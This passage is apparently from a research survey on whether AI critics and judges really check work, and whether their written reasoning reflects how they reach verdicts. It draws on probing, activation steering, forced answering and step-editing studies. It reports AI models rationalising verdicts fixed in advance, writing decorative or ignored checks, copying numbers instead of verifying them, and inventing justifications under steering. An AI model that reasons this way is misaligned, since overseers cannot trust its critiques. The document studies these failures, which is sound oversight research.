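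However, a longer list of reported errors can come from a worse search. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tested agents that hunt for planted defects in apps. Claude Opus filed 237 reports when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 383 in a simpler setup. It found more of the defects in Claude Code, and a larger share of its reports there were correct.

### Checks that look in the right place and miss

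A critic can truthfully report that it examined a file without having checked what mattered in it. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug and 80.2% reported something about that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described what the condition was supposed to do. The copying critic in the pens problem failed in the same way when it read 263 from the solution and reported it as a result.

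Security reviewers have the same weakness. In 68% of the misses that Yang, Yang and colleagues analysed, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. In 74.9% of reviews of code with the flaw repaired, the agent still reported something in a file that had held the flaw. Some of those reports may describe other real problems, but a comment in the right place gives an overseer little reason to conclude that the critic found the flaw.

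Giving one critic more to check can make it miss important errors. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks research-level proofs. When a single verifier was told to check everything (the problem statement, citations, logical structure and every step), it spread its attention too thin and missed critical issues. The paper reports that this happened repeatedly but doesn't give a rate. To fix it, the researchers had one verifier check the structure and sources first, and another check the steps afterwards. With GPT-5.5, the finished system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much splitting the work helped.

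Checking every step helps some critics find errors. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked AI critics to find the first error in solutions to olympiad-level maths problems, either by naming the faulty step directly or by labelling every step as correct or incorrect. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. But a weak critic can label every step without being able to check it, and labelling every step lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, from 45.2 to 33.6.

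### More private reasoning

The same benchmark gives cleaner evidence on private reasoning, because each critic has to label the same steps however long it thinks. Experts had marked 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions. If *a* is the share of correct steps that a critic accepts and *b* is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects, its score is

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

multiplied by 100. A critic that accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and so scores 0. This is a sensible penalty, since the weakest critics in the study accepted nearly every step.

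Pandit and colleagues then raised the reasoning effort from low to high. The score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, rose from 59.69 to 70.93, and that of the larger gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.46 to 74.64. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% of its starting value. The critics could not raise their scores by listing more problems, so they must have judged the steps better.

Pandit and colleagues ran the small model up to 16 times at low effort and took a majority vote, but got almost no improvement. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so a critic needs time on each step more than it needs several rushed attempts. Voting may also be part of the problem. If a critic catches an error in 40% of its runs, a majority vote over three independent runs catches it only 35% of the time.

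Combining several reviews keeps findings that a vote would discard. When Yang, He and colleagues combined five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of pre-merge bugs in the top ten findings rose from 66.6% to 72.4%, at more than five times the cost. The comprehensive prompt produced a slightly larger gain and cost no more than the ordinary one.

Critics that choose between two answers also benefit from thinking first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Giving the non-thinking version seven worked examples used about eight times as much computation as the baseline but added only 4.5 points, so the gain from thinking doesn't come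 only from processing more text.

The gain from thinking was uneven. On the hardest chat comparisons, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On safety questions it rose only from 84.2% to 87.7%, while the non-thinking version reached 95.3% with a written rubric. Even with thinking, the smallest model stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, on both kinds of question. Private reasoning seems to help a critic that can already do the task somewhat, but a clear rubric can help more.

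Recent AI code reviewers also catch more bugs with more effort. In tests by Yang, He and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna caught about 36% of bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, at 23 times the cost. However, Paina and colleagues found that extra effort also makes this model report more. Between the low and extra-high settings, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636, and the share of the maintainers' bugs it caught rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Both figures grew about 3.3 times, so the extra reasoning produced more claims of about the same quality.

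An overseer still shouldn't treat a long chain of thought as a sign that a particular verdict is right. In the security study, each of the eight agents typically wrote more about the flaws it missed than about those it caught. Larger changes took more text and some were harder to review, so the length probably reflects the difficulty of the case. A larger budget can improve a critic's verdicts on average, even though its longest reviews are among its least reliable.

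### More words for each claim

The closest thing to a controlled test of wordiness used models that solve maths problems, not critics. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked 25 models the same questions many times. They then paired solutions in which the same model followed the same plan for the same question but used at least 1.5 times as many tokens in one as in the other.

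Before the pairing, length appeared to reduce accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.252 for one small Qwen3 model, because the model wrote most when it had difficulty. Once the plan was fixed, this apparent harm nearly vanished. For 13 reasoning models trained independently by different developers, longer solutions were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a set of competition problems. For a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, longer solutions were about 2 points more accurate. The gain was larger for some models without reasoning training on easier school problems, reaching 8 points in one case.

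Wang and Reid also had an AI labeller classify the extra text without knowing which answers were right. Checking a result distinguished the longer solutions that did better from those that did worse, both in the DeepSeek family and in the independent reasoning models, while restating or elaborating on a point never did. In a separate experiment, they gave six models concise reasoning padded with fluent filler, and the models did about as well as with the concise version. Every model did better with real explanation of similar length than with the filler, by 2 to 25 points.

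If critics behave in the same way, writing "taking 30 from 288 leaves 258, and taking away 5 more leaves 253" could help a critic that struggles with subtraction, while writing "I carefully recomputed the subtraction" would not. But this extrapolates from solvers, which have to find a route to an answer, to critics, which are given one and can be misled by it.

The review lengths that Yang, He and colleagues report allow a rough check on real critics. On bugs that people had caught before merging, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each made about 2.7 findings per review, but Sonnet used around 260 words per finding and Luna around 116. Sonnet's top five findings caught 64.7% of the bugs, and Luna's caught 63.9%. Sonnet's reviews were therefore more than twice as long but caught only 0.8 percentage points more of the bugs. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the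 extra words were useless.

### What a gain in accuracy implies

If a critic becomes more accurate after more reasoning, the reasoning must have changed some of its verdicts. An increase of 10 percentage points requires at least 10 verdicts in 100 to change, so the thinking mode that Jayarao and colleagues tested must have changed at least a tenth of the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts. The written reasoning may have had no effect on almost all of the others.

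The gain doesn't show which part of the reasoning made the difference. One comparison among twenty may have decided the verdict, or the extra computation may have helped even though the text described something else. Researchers can also shift a critic's verdicts by altering its hidden activations, without adding any checks to its text. A verdict can be right for the wrong reasons, as when a security reviewer flags a dangerous change but cites a flaw the change doesn't have.

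The overseer may also never see a critic's private reasoning, even when that reasoning helped. The critic's verdicts can therefore become more reliable without its critiques showing any more of how it reached them.

Extra text can help the overseer follow the work even if it makes the critic no more accurate, as the recalculating critique of the pens problem does. A lack of improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the extra text is useless.

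## Is the verdict settled before the checks are written?

Even real checks explain a verdict only if the verdict depends on them. If the critic had in effect settled on "accept" before writing the first check, the rest of the critique is a rationalisation, however long it is.

Researchers look at a model's activations to find out whether its verdict is settled before it writes the checks, because the wording of the critique can't show this. They test how early they can predict the verdict from the activations, and whether altering the activations changes the verdict. Most of this work studies models that solve problems, but Zhou and colleagues studied a critic.

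### Probing, forced answers and steering

To build a probe, a researcher records the model's activations at the same point in many runs, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, and trains the probe to predict the model's eventual answer from them. The probe is then tested on new examples. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

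Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models just before they began to reason. When the task was to decide whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, the probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped the models most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

Forced early answering needs no classifier. The researcher cuts the reasoning off partway, adds words that make the model answer at once, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and compares the result with the model's answer after full reasoning. In the pens problem, a researcher could stop the critic after it checks the multiplication and make it accept or reject the solution. If the critic already rejects as often as it does at the end, it didn't need to write out the subtraction to reach its verdict.

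Activation steering tests whether the activations affect the answer. The researcher separately averages the activations from runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", then subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that points from one outcome towards the other. Adding a multiple of it to the activations in a new run pushes the model towards that outcome.

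A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a good experiment also pushes equally hard in an unrelated direction. Cox and colleagues did this, and their steering vector changed more answers than the unrelated push in all five models. One steered model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a reasoning model, however, neither push changed many answers.

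### A critic's state before it checks a step

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a critic's leaning toward a verdict on a step is already present in its activations before it starts to review that step. When Qwen3-8B reviews a solution, it usually writes one paragraph per step, with a blank line between paragraphs. The researchers treated the activations at each blank line as the critic's state just before the next review.

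They took 500 flawed solutions and had the critic review each one 16 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept only the solutions that at least one review accepted in full and at least one review rejected at the right step. The pens solution would qualify if one review passed the 263 and another caught it. In these reviews, they found the paragraph about the faulty step and recorded the state at the blank line before it. The steering vector was

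*d* = average state before correct rejections − average state before false acceptances

Both averages come from the same set of solutions, so the difference should mostly reflect how the reviews diverged and not which problems were easy. In new reviews, the researchers replaced the state *h* at every blank line with

*h′* = ‖*h*‖ (*h* + α*d*) / ‖*h* + α*d*‖

where α sets the strength of the push and ‖*h*‖ is the overall size of *h*. The formula moves the state towards rejection but keeps its size the same. They built a second vector from 500 correct solutions, which pointed from false rejections towards correct acceptances.

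They tested both vectors on the competition maths part of ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the first error. At the best setting, the critic accepted 33.3% fewer flawed solutions with the strictness vector and rejected 56.5% fewer correct ones with the leniency vector. The effects varied smoothly with how strongly the vectors were applied and were largest around layer 22 of 36.

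The state at the blank lines therefore affects what the critic decides. It is less clear whether the verdict was settled by then, and Zhou and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis. A critic has already reviewed the first step when it reaches the blank line before the second. If it worked out 12 × 24 as 240 + 48 in that review, it is probably more likely to redo the subtraction as well, so the state may only reflect the earlier text. The researchers also built the vector from solutions on which the critic went both ways, so in those cases the solution alone had not determined the verdict. And they applied the vector at every blank line, including those after the crucial paragraph, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the state just before that paragraph.

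### A leaning towards a verdict, or a level of care

Before the model writes a paragraph, its state could already hold a verdict on the next step, which the model then uses the paragraph to justify. The state could instead determine how carefully the model checks the step, in which case the verdict would still depend on what the check finds.

The steered critiques seem to favour the second reading, because they contain real calculations. In the algebra example described earlier, the critic accepted the faulty result x + 44 without steering. With the strictness vector, it worked out that −16 + 100 is 84 and that the result should be x + 59. In another case, the unsteered critic repeated a wrong algebraic expansion, while the steered critic did the expansion itself and got the right equation.

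But a critic that leans towards rejection also has to give a reason, and when the step really is wrong, the real error may be the easiest reason to find. The order of the sentences is also consistent with this. In the first example, the unsteered critic calls the step correct before going through the arithmetic, and the steered critic reports an error before recalculating, so the written calculation can't have produced either judgement. The model may have done the arithmetic internally first, or it may have leaned towards "error" and then found one.

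The examples of leniency also fit poorly with the idea that the state sets only the level of care. If it did, steering the critic towards leniency should make it check less. In one example, the unsteered critic rejected a correct area calculation because it found the dimensions in the diagram ambiguous. The steered critic gave a more specific check, citing the labels on the diagram and multiplying 4 by 5, and accepted the step. These are a few examples that the researchers chose as representative, so they can't settle the question.

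A better experiment would steer the critic on matched pairs of correct and faulty steps. For the pens problem, a researcher could prepare one solution that gives 263 and another that gives 253, start both critiques with the same review of the multiplication, and add the strictness vector only at the blank line before the subtraction. The two readings then predict different results for the correct solution:

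| What the state holds | Solution gives 263 | Solution gives 253 |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Critic rejects it and finds the error | Critic rejects it and invents a fault |
| A level of care | Critic recalculates and rejects it | Critic recalculates and accepts it |

The existing results give a partial answer. When Zhou and colleagues applied the strictness vector to every solution, the critic located more errors but also accepted far fewer correct solutions. A push towards rejection would have this effect, but so might closer checking by a small model that makes mistakes of its own. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to read the critiques of correct steps and count the invented faults.

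Unsteered reviews could also help. If the state only sets how careful the critic is, then among paragraphs that recalculate the step, knowing the state should barely improve predictions of whether the critic accepts.

To avoid rejecting so much correct work, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe to estimate from the critic's activations on the prompt whether a solution was correct, and applied the strictness vector only when the solution looked likely to be wrong. This improved the critic's overall score, so the activations held useful information about the solution before the critic started writing. The unsteered critic evidently didn't fully use that information, although the probe had the advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled examples.

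Neither private reasoning nor steering helped Qwen3-8B much on harder problems. On Hard2Verify, the olympiad-level benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, the model in thinking mode with a basic prompt accepted 94.0% of correct solutions but located the first error in only 12.8% of flawed ones. The second figure is its true negative rate, and rejecting a flawed solution but blaming the wrong step doesn't count towards it. A stricter prompt raised the rate to 18.0%, and a majority vote over eight reviews raised it to 18.8%. Selective steering reached 21.5%, but the critic then accepted only about 76% of correct solutions. A critic that can't follow an olympiad proof presumably can't find its errors, however strict or careful it is.

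### Easy questions and hard ones

Models solving problems give better evidence on timing, because researchers have tracked their answers throughout their reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer, forced the model to answer early, and asked another AI model which answer, if any, the reasoning so far had indicated.

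An ordinary probe, which reads one token at a time, did little better than guessing on DeepSeek-R1 (32% accuracy on four-option questions). The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on and combines their activations. It reached 88% accuracy, while the same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28%.

The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where 0 means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on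 the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were much closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

The researchers trained the probes only on the easier questions, which could make answers to the harder ones look less decodable than they were. But forced answering needs no training, and it gave almost the same contrast for DeepSeek-R1 (0.505 and 0.010).

Difficulty also depends on the model. When smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered the same recall questions, their probes generally reached high accuracy later in the reasoning. If critics behave similarly, a strong critic may reach a verdict on 288 − 35 before it writes anything, but form its verdict on a difficult proof as it writes. A long critique of easy work would then be more likely to contain checks that came after the verdict.

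Visible changes of mind were at least partly genuine. Boppana and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. This happened 0.020 times per step in the 215 of 522 responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 times per step in the rest. In one response, about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90% as the model went through the options. The model then wrote that the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

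Still, a particular "wait" doesn't reliably mark the moment of change. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as likely after a shift in the probe's output on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones, and GPT-OSS didn't follow the same pattern. The results also depended on the researchers' choice of time window. Even the most confident responses contained some reversals, so an overseer who reads "let me double-check that" in a critique has only weak evidence that the verdict was still undecided.

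Models sometimes settle on an answer partway through their reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open models to answer after every sentence, and kept only problems where written reasoning had made the models much more confident. The models often favored a wrong answer with confidence for a while before revising it. Then, usually within a single sentence, confidence in the final answer jumped and stayed high. This happened after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in one Gemma model, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after the jump rechecked the answer without changing it. A long critique could also contain some checks that determine the verdict and many more written after it is settled.

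Other decisions form very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about what a classifier achieved from the text alone, then rose to 0.976 at the end. A probe at the end may only be detecting a decision that the model has just written down, so a high AUC there doesn't show that the model decided early.

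### A model that can fill in the verdict first

Some language models, called masked diffusion models, start with a row of blanks for the whole output and fill them in over many steps, in an order the model can determine rather than from left to right. The text at each position can depend on every other position, including those further to the right. The model can therefore write a verdict first and then fill in the justification that appears before it.

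*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested one of these models, LLaDA-8B, on 500 real claims. The model had to label each claim true or false from evidence in the prompt and write a justification of about 48 tokens. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, the model filled in the verdict within the first few steps.

Devasier then stopped the model from filling in the verdict until it had written a given share of the justification. Accuracy was 86.2% without a delay and 86.6% when the model had to write 25% first, but much of that early text was only formatting. Accuracy fell to 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The model often favoured the right verdict early on, then moved away from it as errors built up in the justification.

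In a further test, Devasier filled in the wrong verdict and had the model write a justification to go with it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56% it didn't, usually because the model reasoned badly (37%) or invented facts (13%).

Devasier also reversed the test by giving the model these flawed justifications and leaving only the verdict blank. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by human annotators. The model therefore settles on a verdict early when it can, but follows the written justification when that comes first.

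The comparison with ordinary critics is limited because they write in a fixed order. An ordinary critic that puts its verdict last can't fill in the verdict before the checks, so every check is already part of its input when it generates the verdict. An early verdict in LLaDA-8B is a word the model has already generated, whereas an ordinary critic's early verdict can only be predicted from its activations. Delaying the verdict also makes LLaDA-8B write in an order it would not otherwise use, which may itself lower accuracy.

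The task was also an easy one for studying justifications, because the prompt supplied the evidence. For two ordinary models, putting the justification before the verdict changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. One of them, Qwen3-8B, reasoned privately before answering in either order, so even its "verdict first" answers came after reasoning.

### Why a decodable verdict is not yet a fixed one

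A verdict is decodable at some point in a critique if a probe can predict it from the activations there. It is fixed if nothing that the critic might plausibly write afterwards would change it. With *h* for the activations at that point, *v* for a verdict and the earlier notation for setting a value, a decodable verdict requires that

Pr(verdict = *v* | *h*) is high

while a fixed verdict requires that

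Pr(verdict = *v* | *h*, do(later checks = *c*)) is high for every plausible *c*

A verdict can be predictable before the check is written and still depend on the check. For example, a critic might always write out the subtraction correctly and base its verdict on the result. Anyone who sees the wrong answer, 263, in the solution can predict that this critic will reject it, and so can a probe that reads the 263 from the critic's activations. But if someone made the critic write 263 as its own result, it would accept the solution.

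An answer that is predictable before the reasoning starts can still change. On the anachronism questions, where Cox and colleagues could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance, every model changed more than half of its answers when they swapped in misleading reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found something similar without changing the text. They probed two reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an outside tool. The probe's AUC for predicting that decision was above 0.9 before any reasoning, dipped early in the reasoning, and then recovered. The decision it read at the start matched the one at the end a little over 80% of the time, so just under a fifth changed.

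Steering experiments so far can't close this gap. At the strongest setting, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction of steering. A vector from an unrelated task changed none. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" when the model had only a volume control. Unsteered, the model explained that it couldn't play music. Steered, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. That is a clear rationalisation, but the researchers kept steering while the model reasoned, as did Cox and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues steered at every blank line. These experiments show that a direction in the activations can control a decision, but not whether the state before the reasoning had already determined it.

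A probe can also pick up something other than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. On puzzles with several candidates, they probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

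Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Even before the model had mentioned any option, its final answer was easier to decode than the option it would mention next. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe matched its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so the probe wasn't just solving the question. The two experiments used different tasks, models and probes, and Han and colleagues couldn't identify which difference mattered. The concern also applies to critics. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, the word "correct" or "error" comes almost immediately after the blank line, so the state there may mostly reflect the critic's next few words.

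Forcing a critic to answer can similarly create a verdict that it didn't have. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tests whether an AI judge's verdict on two responses can be read from its first token alone. On 924 pairs, three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict if left alone. When forced to, they picked the same position in both orders 89.7% of the time, almost always the first position. When they could write before deciding, the figure was 47.5%. The forced answers in these cases mostly showed a preference for whichever response came first. Even when a judge did open with a verdict, it sometimes reasoned its way to the other one, in up to 5.5% of cases.

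Waiting until the critic states its verdict doesn't help either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the probabilities of the words in a judge's verdict field to estimate how close the judge had come to a different verdict. But the reasoning above the field had already settled the verdict, and the field only repeated it.

A judge's activations can also contain information that its verdict doesn't follow. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 AI judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still agreed 68.6% of the time. They therefore distinguish between information a probe can decode,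 activations that can change the verdict, and information the judge used. They had evidence for the first two but not the third.

Failing to decode a verdict doesn't prove that it is still open, either. In most of the judges they tested, researchers could change the verdict by altering activations at an earlier layer than the one where they could read it directly. To find out whether a verdict is fixed, a researcher has to change what the critic writes next and see whether the verdict changes too.

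## Do the written checks change the verdict?

To test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, researchers stop the reasoning early, delete a step, insert an error or reword a passage, and see whether the answer changes. Almost all of these experiments use solvers, which work out their own answers to problems, rather than critics, which review someone else's work. A solver's step usually produces something the next step needs, while a critic's check often only confirms what is already on the page. The results therefore may not apply to critics, and the tests researchers have run on critics are cruder.

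### Editing a critique

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced early answering and step removal in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to test whether a model needs its written reasoning. Later studies adapted these tests. Cox and colleagues, for example, replaced all of a model's reasoning with an ellipsis in one test and inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer in another.

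The same edits would work on the pens problem critique that recalculates the answer. It confirms the multiplication, subtracts 35 from 288 in two stages to get 253, adds 35 back to the solution's 263 as a second test, and rejects the solution.

| Edit | If the critic still rejects | If the critic now accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the multiplication and ask for a verdict | It didn't need to write the later checks | Something in the later checks mattered |
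| Delete the subtraction | It had another route, such as adding back or subtracting internally | The verdict depended on the subtraction |
| Change the subtraction's result to 263 | The written result didn't settle the verdict, or the critic noticed the edit | The verdict followed the written result |
| Reword the subtraction but keep its numbers | The exact words made no difference | The wording had an effect of its own |

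Rewording is mainly a control. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instructs a model to reword the reasoning while keeping all the information and the order of the steps. If rewording alone changes many verdicts, then a changed verdict after an inserted error is weak evidence that the error caused the change.

The outcome also depends on what the model is allowed to write after the edit. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, with all its reasoning removed, still solved 46.33% of competition maths problems when it could write freely, because it redid the work. It solved none when it had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". A critic could likewise redo a deleted subtraction in its next sentence. Forcing an immediate verdict prevents this, but can also produce a verdict the critic hadn't reached.

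*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance without editing the model's text. It compares how often the model reaches the same final answer when it continues from just before the step and from just after it. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations from before the subtraction end in rejection, compared with 95 of 100 from after it. The subtraction's importance is then 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

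Editing a step gives the model new information, which makes a changed answer hard to interpret. *CRoS* (2026) points out that the model may react to that information even if its answer never depended on the original step. For example, a critic might accept the pens solution because someone wrote "258 − 5 = 263" into its critique, though it would have rejected the solution with no written subtraction. *CRoS* therefore scrambles the order of the steps without changing their content.

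A step can also influence an answer in a way that the text doesn't describe. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the steps that a model's predictions depend on with the steps that logically support them. If the critic's rejection depended on its multiplication check, for instance, the critique would still misrepresent the reason for the verdict, because the multiplication counts in the solution's favour. Across maths and multi-step question answering, the paper's measure of this mismatch was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

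### Decorative steps and ignored checks

Deleting or altering one step at a time misses checks that have backups. The score in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* deals with this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with slightly wrong numbers in all of them. Each time, the researchers alter the step itself, force an answer, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. The score is

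½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The adding-back check in the pens critique illustrates the score, using invented figures. When the correct subtraction before it is intact, altering the check might lower the critic's confidence in rejection from 0.99 to 0.97, a drop of 0.02. When the subtraction has also been altered, only the adding-back check still exposes the error, and altering it might lower the confidence from 0.80 to 0.10, a drop of 0.70. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.70) = 0.36. A test that never altered the subtraction would have measured only the 0.02 drop.

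The researchers count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This suggests the low scores weren't just due to steps duplicating one another.

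Some of the decorative steps were checks. To test these, the researchers put wrong numbers into the steps before a self-verification passage but left the calculation in the passage correct, so it exposed the error. The model sometimes followed this calculation and recovered, but at other times ignored it and gave the wrong answer.

The researchers partly repaired this failure by adding the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps to the activations at the words of the ignored check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases where the model had ignored its own correct verification. A critic with the same failure would write "263 + 35 is 298, not 288" and then accept the solution.

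Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for steps that come after an answer has stabilised. They followed nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems and used the activations after each step to estimate the probability of the correct answer. This estimate often didn't match the text. For example, the probability was sometimes already high before the text reached the answer. In 58.0% of these mismatches, the model was writing a step that barely changed the estimate.

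Li and colleagues then examined 314 responses that contained such steps. The answer never changed during any of these steps, and 90.1% of them moved the estimated probability by less than 0.001. These results partly follow from how the researchers selected the steps, since they chose ones where the estimate hardly moved.

Their edits to the text are better evidence. Replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, but this comparison is weaker because a random cut is more likely to come before the model has worked out the answer.

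### A check that confirms correct work

Models often recheck their work, but the rechecks rarely change anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps that four reasoning models wrote on competition maths. Reflections on the model's own reasoning often made up at least a third of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it. Reflection was most common on the easiest of the four problem sets.

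Those figures don't show that the rechecks are fake, because a real check that confirms a correct result also changes nothing. When the pens critic multiplies 12 by 24 and gets 288, as the solution does, the match confirms that the first step is right. Deleting that check would leave the verdict as it was, whether the critic did the multiplication or just copied the number. Good checking of mostly correct work will confirm most of it. If 5% of a model's intermediate results are wrong, a perfect recheck of all of them would confirm the other 95%.

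The objection also shows that deleting a check is a poor way to test whether the verdict depends on it. Deletion compares the check's actual result with no result, rather than with a different result. A critic inclined to accept a tidy solution will accept it in both cases, even if a different result from the check was the only thing that could have led the critic to reject it.

Changing the check's result creates a different ambiguity when the work is correct. Suppose someone edits the critique to read "12 × 24 is 278, not 288". A critic that relies on its own text will reject a correct step. A better critic will catch the error, redo the multiplication and still accept the step. The test will then count the better critic's check as having no influence, which makes its checks look more decorative than the first critic's.

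We can tell whether a critic performs and uses the checks it writes only if the solution contains an error. The flawed solution in the table below gives 264 pens, a whole number, so the critic can no longer spot the error by noticing a fraction of a pen.

| What the critic does with the subtraction | Solution gives 253 | Solution gives 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Performs it and uses the result | Confirms 253, accepts | Finds the mismatch, rejects |
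| Performs it and ignores the result | Confirms 253, accepts | Finds the mismatch, accepts |
| Copies the solution's number | "Confirms" 253, accepts | "Confirms" 264, accepts |

On the correct solution, a researcher can't tell the three critics apart by comparing their unedited critiques. On the flawed one, the first critic gives a different verdict from the other two, and the second and third write different text. A rejection still wouldn't prove that the written subtraction determined the verdict, since the critic could have subtracted internally first. To test this, a researcher would have to change the result to 264 in the critique of the flawed solution and see whether the critic switched to accepting the solution.

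Most of the solver studies don't meet this condition. Long and colleagues come closer with a practical test. When a model began a recheck, their system looked up similar past rechecks and, if those had nearly always confirmed the result, prompted the model to move on. This cut the text by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy. Many rechecks were therefore dispensable, but the system removed only those it predicted would be, and a dispensable recheck may still have genuinely tested the result.

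When researchers plant errors in the work, a critic may respond to something other than the error. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), two AI judges accepted solutions more often when researchers carried a wrong final answer consistently through the text than when they made a smaller, isolated change. The judges may have been looking for contradictions more than redoing the maths.

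### Difficulty

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports an experiment in which the researchers introduced an error in every trial. They took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined the outcome, and if it reached a wrong one, the error had usually spread.

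Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations in easy school maths and 64.5% in harder, multi-step arithmetic. The size of the change affected these rates by at most four percentage points within each task. Wrong claims in words led to wrong answers in 6.5% and 18.6% of continuations, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast between tasks for numerical errors, at about 12% and 78%.

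Subject matter had a similar effect on multiple-choice questions with a fixed format. Errors spread in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for the model being tested, so the results fit the idea that a model relies on the text it has written when it can't easily reach the answer another way.

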